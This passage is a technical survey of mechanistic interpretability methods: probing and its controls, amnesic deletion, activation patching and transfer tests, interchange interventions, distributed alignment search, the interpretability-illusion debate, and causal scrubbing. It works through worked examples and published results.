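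Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, and patching did not identify the heads they came from. Function vector heads thus have the larger causal effect, while concept vector heads encode the concept more consistently. A high patching score does not show that a head represents a task abstractly, and an abstract representation need not drive the answer.

Heads that respond to the task can work against the right answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate function vector heads by how much their contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. Some supported the right answer and others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. In one Pythia-410M task, removing the supporters lowered the right answer's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing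 both barely changed it, so ablating only the whole group would have made these heads look irrelevant.

Removing cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two tasks and three models, although the models often started not far above chance. Their role also depends on the task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang tested it on antonyms.

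## Reading information out of a component and moving it to another prompt

The comparison of concept vectors and function vectors showed that the heads that encode a concept most consistently are often not the ones that drive the model's answer. Researchers had found the same gap between encoding information and using it years earlier, while working with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a component's activation. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on new text, the activation carries information about the property.

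### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself. If an activation identifies the current word, a large enough probe can memorise a tag for each word without the activation containing any grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this goes. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them. Selectivity is then the difference between two accuracies:

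selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. An MLP probe got 97.3% of the real parts of speech right, but also 92.8% of the random tags. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. Accuracy on the real tags alone would hide the MLP probe's far greater capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This is possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

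*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using control tasks. A control task gives each word one fixed tag, which is rather unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probing.

A different problem arises when researchers skip the training and subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used this method to find a direction for whether a model senses that someone is testing it. He wrapped identical tasks in 36 pairs of wordings, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Directions from the same pair of wordings were almost identical on different tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but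 directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. These activations evidently contain some readable information, but much of it reflects the experimenter's phrasing.

### Information that the model does not need

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help because it never varied. Yet probes could read tense from the models' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses.

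Most of that information came from the models' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. Training did not specifically reward removing the information, so much of it stayed.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore tested what happens when a property is removed. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. They then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

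Deleting coarse part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random deletion left it at 89.7%. A probe could also easily read where a phrase begins, with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above normal. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample. The finding about phrases also applies only to the last layer. Accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict and deleted phrase boundaries from its middle layers.

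### How to delete a property

Repeated deletion can remove much more than the target property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For words' grammatical roles, the original method needed 779 deletions and left BERT with an accuracy of 8.7%. But 779 random deletions left it with only 4.7%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical roles. Mean projection, which deletes one direction per class, lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for its random control. BERT does seem to use this information, but far less than the first drop suggested.

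Deleting too little is just as misleading, and many studies remove only the one direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows the problem with two coordinates. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe recovers y perfectly from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first copy, even though y is still there, and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though it needs y. Neither result therefore shows whether the model needs y.

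Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. In every case checked, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy. Jiang then used the repeated deletion from amnesic probing, with random deletions of the same size to control for general damage. In two pretrained models, the repeated deletion removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while the random deletions removed under 3%. Some activations that had looked irrelevant were in fact needed for most of the task accuracy.

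Probes and models can also rely on different parts of the same activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in a Gemma model and split its direction into sparse autoencoder features. They also ranked features by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Over five runs, ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features from the probe's list alone and 1.0% for random features. The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true, so the shared features push the model towards saying "True".

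Instead of deleting a property, researchers can change its value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". It used separate probes to check whether each method changed the grammatical number of the subject (boy) without changing that of the other noun (keys). Methods that changed singular to plural were more reliable at every layer than methods that tried to erase number, although no method was reliable at all layers.

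Changing a value can also test whether a component misrepresents a property, which deleting the value cannot. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a component represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the component can misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the stored part of speech to "noun" should make BERT accept the sentence.

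### Four tests of one head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put these kinds of evidence side by side and added a harder one. He studied attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered five kinds of task (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times), with 25 prompts for each. He asked four questions:

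1. Necessity: does zeroing the head make the right answer less likely, and hurt this task more than the others?
2. Decodability: can a simple probe read the task or operation from the head's activation?
3. Repair: after zeroing the head, does putting back its normal activation on the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Transfer: does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original one?

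Quirke measured repair separately at the positions of the prompt and of the answer:

repair = (damage from zeroing − damage remaining) / damage from zeroing

A value of 1 means that restoring the activation at those positions undid all the damage. This is useful for finding when the model depends on the head, but it is little evidence of what the head contributes, because putting back everything that was removed will often help, whatever it was.

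Probes on the selected sets of five heads identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. However, probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks just as well, so being able to read the task from the selected heads is no reason to single them out.

### The clock-time case

The clock-time prompts ask what time it is some number of hours after or before a given time. In Qwen, zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability to about 15% of the normal value. The largest damage to any other kind of task was 0.486. The leading head, 0.0, looked like a good candidate for a head that tells the model which operation to perform. When Quirke zeroed it alone, restoring its activation at prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage, and restoring it at answer positions repaired 0.06. (For all five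 heads together, the prompt-side figure was 0.72.)

Suppose the answer to the source prompt is the time 2 hours after 3:00, and the answer to the target prompt is the time 2 hours before 3:00. If head 0.0 carries the instruction to add, moving its activation from source to target should make the source's answer, 5:00, more likely. In Quirke's addition and subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. Taken alone, this result looks like a successful transfer of addition.

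In the control, the source and target prompts use the same operation but differ in other details. If the head carried only the operation, the patch would add nothing new to the target and the source answer should hardly change, but it rose by 1.338 nats. The patch evidently promotes the source answer even when the operations are the same, so the 1.209 is not evidence that the head carries addition. Quirke also found that unrelated candidates, including impossible answers, rose along with the source answer. He concludes that the patch moves the general context of the source prompt.

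This is not very surprising for a head in the first layer, which can read only the tokens, not the results of earlier components. It may well respond to "after" or "before", but it can also respond to the other words and numbers. However, the control does not rule out a contribution from the operation. The two kinds of prompt pair also differ in other ways, so subtracting 1.338 from 1.209 does not give the effect of addition.

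Other heads failed in a simpler way. The table lists three whose prompt-side repair was nearly complete.

| Head | Task | Repair from prompt positions | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8.11 | Comparing numbers | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama 0.5 | Properties of digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Mistral 25.12 | Dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Ablating the Mistral head hurts performance on dates in particular, and restoring its own activation fully repairs the damage. The kind of task can be read with 93% accuracy from the set of five heads that includes it. Yet moving the head's activation to an opposite prompt has essentially no effect.

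### What a failed transfer leaves open

Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. Those combinations include every model and every kind of task, but most of the results for these heads have no confidence intervals, and they come from small sets of prompts built from fixed templates.

A failed transfer is evidence against a portable state only if the test would have detected one. To check this, Quirke added a function vector to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. The head transfers were done under this harder condition, because the target prompt still specified a task.

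The second check did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a small two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10, using three random seeds. With one seed, the model formed a compact state for the operation at the position of the instruction. Changing that state made the model follow the other operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models formed no strong state, so they provided no test of the method. The successful check used a direction in the residual stream, not the output of an attention head.

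These checks do not show that the test could find a portable state in the heads of a large model. Such a state may also be spread across many heads or sit in the MLP layers. If ten heads register the word "before" and the output of one is replaced, the other nine still signal subtraction. Quirke therefore says that the failures do not prove that no such state exists.

He also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction inside expressions like (a + b) × c. The operation was easy to read from it, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to switch from addition to subtraction and 32 the other way. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 10.9% for each switch, which rules out a large effect from that direction at that layer. For one of the two switches, though, the intervention barely affected the model.

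### Is portability a fair demand?

Whether a head's output should have an effect in another prompt depends on what the head is said to do. "This head selects addition" implies that the head sends a signal that later components act on. Moving that signal into a subtraction prompt should then have some effect, at least once the experimenter has also replaced any competing copies. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass a similar test, since their position signal still works when it comes from a sentence with different names.

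Moving an activation is a poor test of a claim like "this head adds", because the operation is in the weights and the activation contains only its result. In the number example, patching the comparing H carries the larger number into another run, but not the ability to compare. Likewise, a name mover's output carries "Mary" to another prompt, but not the copying operation. The copy score was better evidence for the "name mover" label because it tested the weights.

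Some components also have a function only in a particular context. When a cash register adds 27 and 15, the units column produces a carry of 1, and the register needs a component to store it. Moving that component's state into 21 + 13, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 34 to 44. Moving it into a subtraction would not turn the subtraction into an addition. The label "carry" implies that the state can be moved between additions, so it would be unreasonable to reject the label because the state does nothing useful elsewhere.

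Function vectors can also be only partly portable. Opiełka and colleagues took a vector for "antonym" from French prompts and added it to an English one, which raised the probability of French words for "sweet" as the opposite of "salty". The vector carried over the language of the French prompts along with the antonym relation, so "antonym vector" is too broad a name for it.

Quirke's demand seems fair for the claim he tests, that a head carries a reusable choice of operation. It seems too strong as a condition on functional labels in general. As he suggests, the Llama and Mistral heads may help the model keep track of the prompt. Testing that would require specifying what each head stores and how later components use it, then moving the head's activation between prompts for which this account predicts a definite change in the answer.

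## Swapping the variables of a hypothesized algorithm: interchange interventions

An account of what a component stores and how later components use it describes a small algorithm, which researchers can test. They write the algorithm down, decide which part of the network should hold each intermediate result, and copy the activations of one of those parts from a run on one input into a run on another. If the account is right, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's does when the corresponding intermediate result is swapped. This use of activation patching is called an interchange intervention.

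Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe three steps. The first is to write the hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The second is to match each variable to a site in the network, which gives an alignment map. The third is to swap a site's state between two inputs, swap the matching variable in the causal model, and compare the network's output with the causal model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it specifies the algorithm before searching for its location, whereas a patching sweep starts with the location.

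### Testing an adder

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, stores S at a site L, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, taking S from the source and everything else from the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the state of L in the base run with its state from the source run should also make the network output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

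If L held only y, the same patch would give 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. If it held the total, the patch would give 15. An ordinary sweep measures how far the output moves away from 6, or towards 15, so patching L could have a large effect in all three cases. The interchange intervention can distinguish the cases because each hypothesis implies a different output.

The choice of inputs still matters. With this pair, a site that held only x or only z would also give 9, because each source number is three larger than its counterpart. With (4, 7, 5) as the source, each possibility gives a different output: 9 for x alone, 11 for y alone, 8 for z alone, 14 for x + y and 16 for the total. But no source can distinguish a site that stores the sum from one that stores x and y side by side for a later component to add, because swapping the whole site replaces both numbers.

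Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [ N(b, with L set to L(s)) = A(b, with V set to V(s)) ]

N is the network, A is the algorithm, V is the variable matched to site L, and the sum covers n pairs of a base b and a source s. The square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. If they agree for every pair and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for these interventions. (Causal scrubbing, a related test, instead randomizes whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.)

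A high score can mean little if the algorithm predicts no change for most pairs, because a site with no influence on the output passes all such pairs as long as the network normally answers correctly. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports separate accuracies for pairs in which the source changes the variable and pairs in which it does not. It criticises several earlier studies for mixing the two.

### Sentences in place of sums

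Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A version of BERT trained on the task got 88.5% of test examples right, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%. The hypothesized algorithm works out the logical relation between each pair of matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and combines these relations into an answer. A swap might replace the relation between the objects in one example with the relation from another.

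They took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs for each variable and candidate site. Not expecting perfect agreement, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions and at least one changed the answer. BERT had a substantial group for almost every variable, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The algorithm therefore describes BERT only on the examples in BERT's groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a similar graph of successful swaps to separate inputs that a hypothesis explains well from those it does not.

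Probes could decode the relation between the two objects from nearly every site that Geiger and colleagues checked, even after subtracting accuracy on a control task, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few sites. The best was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective that describes the object in the first sentence.

### Learning the subspace

Trying sites one by one is slow, and it assumes that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can fail in a network with two hidden neurons. It computes "p and q", with true coded as 1 and false as 0:

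h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers "true" when the output is positive, and it is right on all four inputs. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stores p. In the base input, p is false and q is true. In the source input, both are true. If so, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should change the answer to "true". But the swap only raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, which gives an output of −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

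Each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees puts p on one new axis and q on the other, and every swap along these axes then produces the output that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. The network represents the hypothesized variables in combinations of neurons, not in single neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and replaces only the part of the state that lies in a chosen subspace:

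h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the site's states on the base and the source, and P projects onto the subspace. Training adjusts the subspace so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

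Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take four items, w, x, y and z, and judge whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word. The variable there was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

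The entailment subspace could be split into one part for each word, so it stored the words themselves rather than a judgement about them. The subspaces for w = x and y = z could not be split this way, although their score was also perfect. The adder has the same ambiguity, since a site can hold either a sum or the two numbers still to be added. An IIA of 100% for a single variable can therefore leave the operation claim about its site unsettled.

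### How Alpaca compares prices

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Each prompt contains an instruction to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

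They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA across sites, from the best of three training runs, and the approximate score with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
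| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range | The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Because the four algorithms always give the same answers, only interventions can distinguish them. Suppose the base asks about a price of 2.00 and a range of 3.00 to 8.00, and the source asks about 9.50 and a range of 4.00 to 9.00. The right answer to both is no. The source price is above its lower limit and the base price is below its upper limit, so inserting the result of the source's lower-limit check into the base should change the answer to yes. Inserting the source's midpoint or range instead should leave the answer as no.

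The first two algorithms are compatible, since checking the lower limit is half of checking both. Wu and colleagues rejected the midpoint and range algorithms, whose scores were only about 0.10 above the random rotation's score. This rejection is fair for the sites and subspaces they searched. As they point out, a failed search does not prove a variable is absent, because the network might store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

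DAS fits many parameters (16.8 million in the rotation alone), so it might find structure in any network. Wu and colleagues tested this by running DAS on a model of the same design with random weights. The IIA reached up to 69%, close to the rejected algorithms' scores in Alpaca and to the 66% obtained by always giving the most common answer. It fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

The subspaces in Alpaca still worked after such changes. The lower-bound subspace, trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49, scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The algorithm with both bounds scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction and 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". It still scored 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca got wrong, so the model probably makes the same comparisons on those prompts and goes wrong at another step.

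### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable. One part supplies the algorithms and the pairs of inputs, and researchers supply the subspaces. Each swap must change one variable without disturbing others. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the hypothesized algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D, and the source labels them W to Z and has the right answer second. Swapping the position should produce B, and swapping the letter should produce X.

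The table shows average IIA (in per cent) across layers for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from a later competition.

| Method | Position of right choice | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
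| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole state | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | – | 53 (65) | 70 (79) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81 (94) | – | 70 (78) |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it alone builds its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while the other methods choose from existing directions. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons, even though researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions.

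The carry was much harder to find. For example, swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The swaps did no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

They also returned to the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, whose combined output signals both the name and the position of the subject. When they assigned each whole head to one signal, the best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. Learned directions within the heads separated the two signals better, with a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. Merullo and colleagues had already found a position signal in 8.10, so assigning that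 whole head to the name was too coarse.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Only one team entered this part. It added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country by 12 points, but the only version tested on the carry did not improve the score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which tests another method against DAS, says it follows the benchmark in reporting single runs. When it repeated one test three times, its method's score varied by only 0.9 points either way, so the 12-point gain is probably real.

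It is less clear what the gain means. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, just as a large probe can memorise tags. If the map is unrestricted, causal abstraction is provably trivial.

Even linear subspaces can score too well. On CausalGym, a benchmark that measures effect size rather than accuracy, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of patching the whole state, depending on model size, although DAS replaces only part of the state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) attributes the excess to the training objective, which rewards DAS for finding directions with large effects. Of the seven methods on the benchmark, only DAS consistently beat whole-state patching.

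### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way in which a partial patch can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first neuron holds x, but the output does not depend on it. The second would change the output if it were active, but it is dormant, meaning it is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

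Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along h₁ alone or h₂ alone changes nothing. Now take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along it because they differ in h₁. The patch adds that difference back along the same direction, half of it through h₂:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

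The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works for any pair of numbers, although neither neuron it alters carries the number to the output in a normal run. It uses the information in h₁ to switch on h₂, and puts the network into a state that no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find one direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second in an IOI sentence, once in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier work had attributed almost no role in the task to that MLP layer.

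The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions cannot affect anything later. They therefore repeated each patch using only the part of the learned direction that later components can read. For the residual stream, this was the part that the name movers' queries read. The table shows how much the logit difference fell and, in brackets, how often the model switched to the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

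| Patch | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Readable part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that nothing reads is removed, and patching the whole MLP state slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect. It is also similar to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. This is good evidence that the model uses the residual stream direction. Patching that direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so a larger effect does not by itself show that a direction is spurious.

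Makelov and colleagues admit they cannot strictly rule out another explanation, that the MLP contains two real position signals that normally cancel. But they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the direction's existence is little evidence of what the layer learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained cancelling copies of it.

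### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that such directions reflect how a network represents information. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include some of that variation. They argue that if the unread part had to be removed, even h₃ in the copying network would be rejected. That direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which it reads. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

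This calculation uses the second part at its reduced length, whereas the standard patching formula requires a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but using the standard formula weakens it, because the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and so reads only one direction, and after rescaling both candidates have the same readable part. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works, and the results from GPT-2 small are better evidence.

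They object to how the IOI result was measured. The MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction even when the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives the same answer.

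Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share one signal, and a component that supplies half of it may never change the answer on its own. An experiment in Wu and colleagues' reply supports this reasoning. When they trained a direction for name position in each layer 8 head separately, every head had an IIA of zero, including 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. A low IIA for one component is therefore weak evidence that it contributes nothing.

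The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 small than the word "illusion" suggests. Both find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where the reply reports an IIA of about 70%, and both conclude that the MLP contributes almost nothing to it. They disagree about whether the MLP direction is a false positive or has too low an IIA to count as a positive at all.

They also ask for different evidence. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal at that token position can bypass the patch, and then checking the direction's role with evidence other than its effect on the output. In their own study, they removed the unread part of the direction, patched the whole component, and found which heads write to the direction. Wu and colleagues ask for a high IIA, training on many examples, and testing on held-out examples. They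 object to a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, because it learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, which would not help explain how the model recalls facts.

Each set of checks can catch errors that the other misses. Testing on new examples does not reveal that the direction in the copying network is misleading, because that direction works for every pair of numbers. The MLP direction also had its 46.7% effect on names and sentence templates that were not in its training data. A direction fitted to one pair of facts could consist entirely of activity that later layers read and still fail on another pair.

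## Randomizing everything a hypothesis calls irrelevant: causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test the variables that a hypothesis includes. But a hypothesis also implies that many things do not matter: certain heads, certain connections, and every detail of an activation apart from the feature it should carry. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of all these implications at once. The test randomly replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies this is harmless, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

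### The hypothesis and the tree

A hypothesis has three parts, (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computational graph, in which nodes are computations and arrows show which results feed into which. It includes the calculation of the loss, so the right answer is one of its inputs.
- I is the interpretation graph, a smaller graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand.
- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I to a different node of G. Every arrow in I must have a matching arrow in G.

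Under the hypothesis, anything in G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant. The correspondence specifies which activation goes with which feature, but not how the activation encodes that feature.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Nodes A, B and C feed into the output node, D. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are irrelevant.

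This permits replacing A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. It also permits replacing C's activation with its activation on any input.

To make many replacements at once, the method treats the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every route from input to output. It then works backwards from the output. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, one pass might go like this:

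1. For D, pick a random input with the same answer as (5, 6, 7), such as (1, 9, 2).
2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (2, 7, 5). For B, pick one that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on the second number, such as (6, 4, 0).
3. For C, pick any input, such as (0, 8, 8).
4. Run A with 2 as its first number and B with 4 as its second, taking their other numbers from further random inputs.
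5. Let D combine the three results, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, A now gives "no" and B gives "yes", so D still gives "yes". A originally gave "yes" because the first number was 5, but the hypothesis implies that only the combined answer has to stay the same. No part of the network is now processing (5, 6, 7). The scrubbed loss is the average loss from repeating this procedure for many reference inputs.

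Redwood Research chose random replacement over zero or mean ablation because the hypothesis is only that C carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work without C. An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally uses parts M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is silent. M2's average is zero in this example, so setting M2 to its average makes it look silent. M3 then takes over, and M2 appears irrelevant. A random replacement leaves M2 active but wrong, so performance falls.

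The scrubbed loss is hard to read alone, so the researchers convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_base − L_scrubbed) / (L_base − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_base is the loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

One of the two case studies tested the textbook account of induction heads on a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The researchers used web text and scored only the predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because continuing an earlier match often helps predict what comes after them. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text as input. The study reports its percentages as shares of this 0.053 difference.

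In the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token vectors, and its keys come from a previous token head in the first layer. The researchers tested each claim separately by replacing all other inputs to the queries, keys or values with those from the random text. They then tested all three claims together and revised the hypothesis four times.

| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
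|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical output of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
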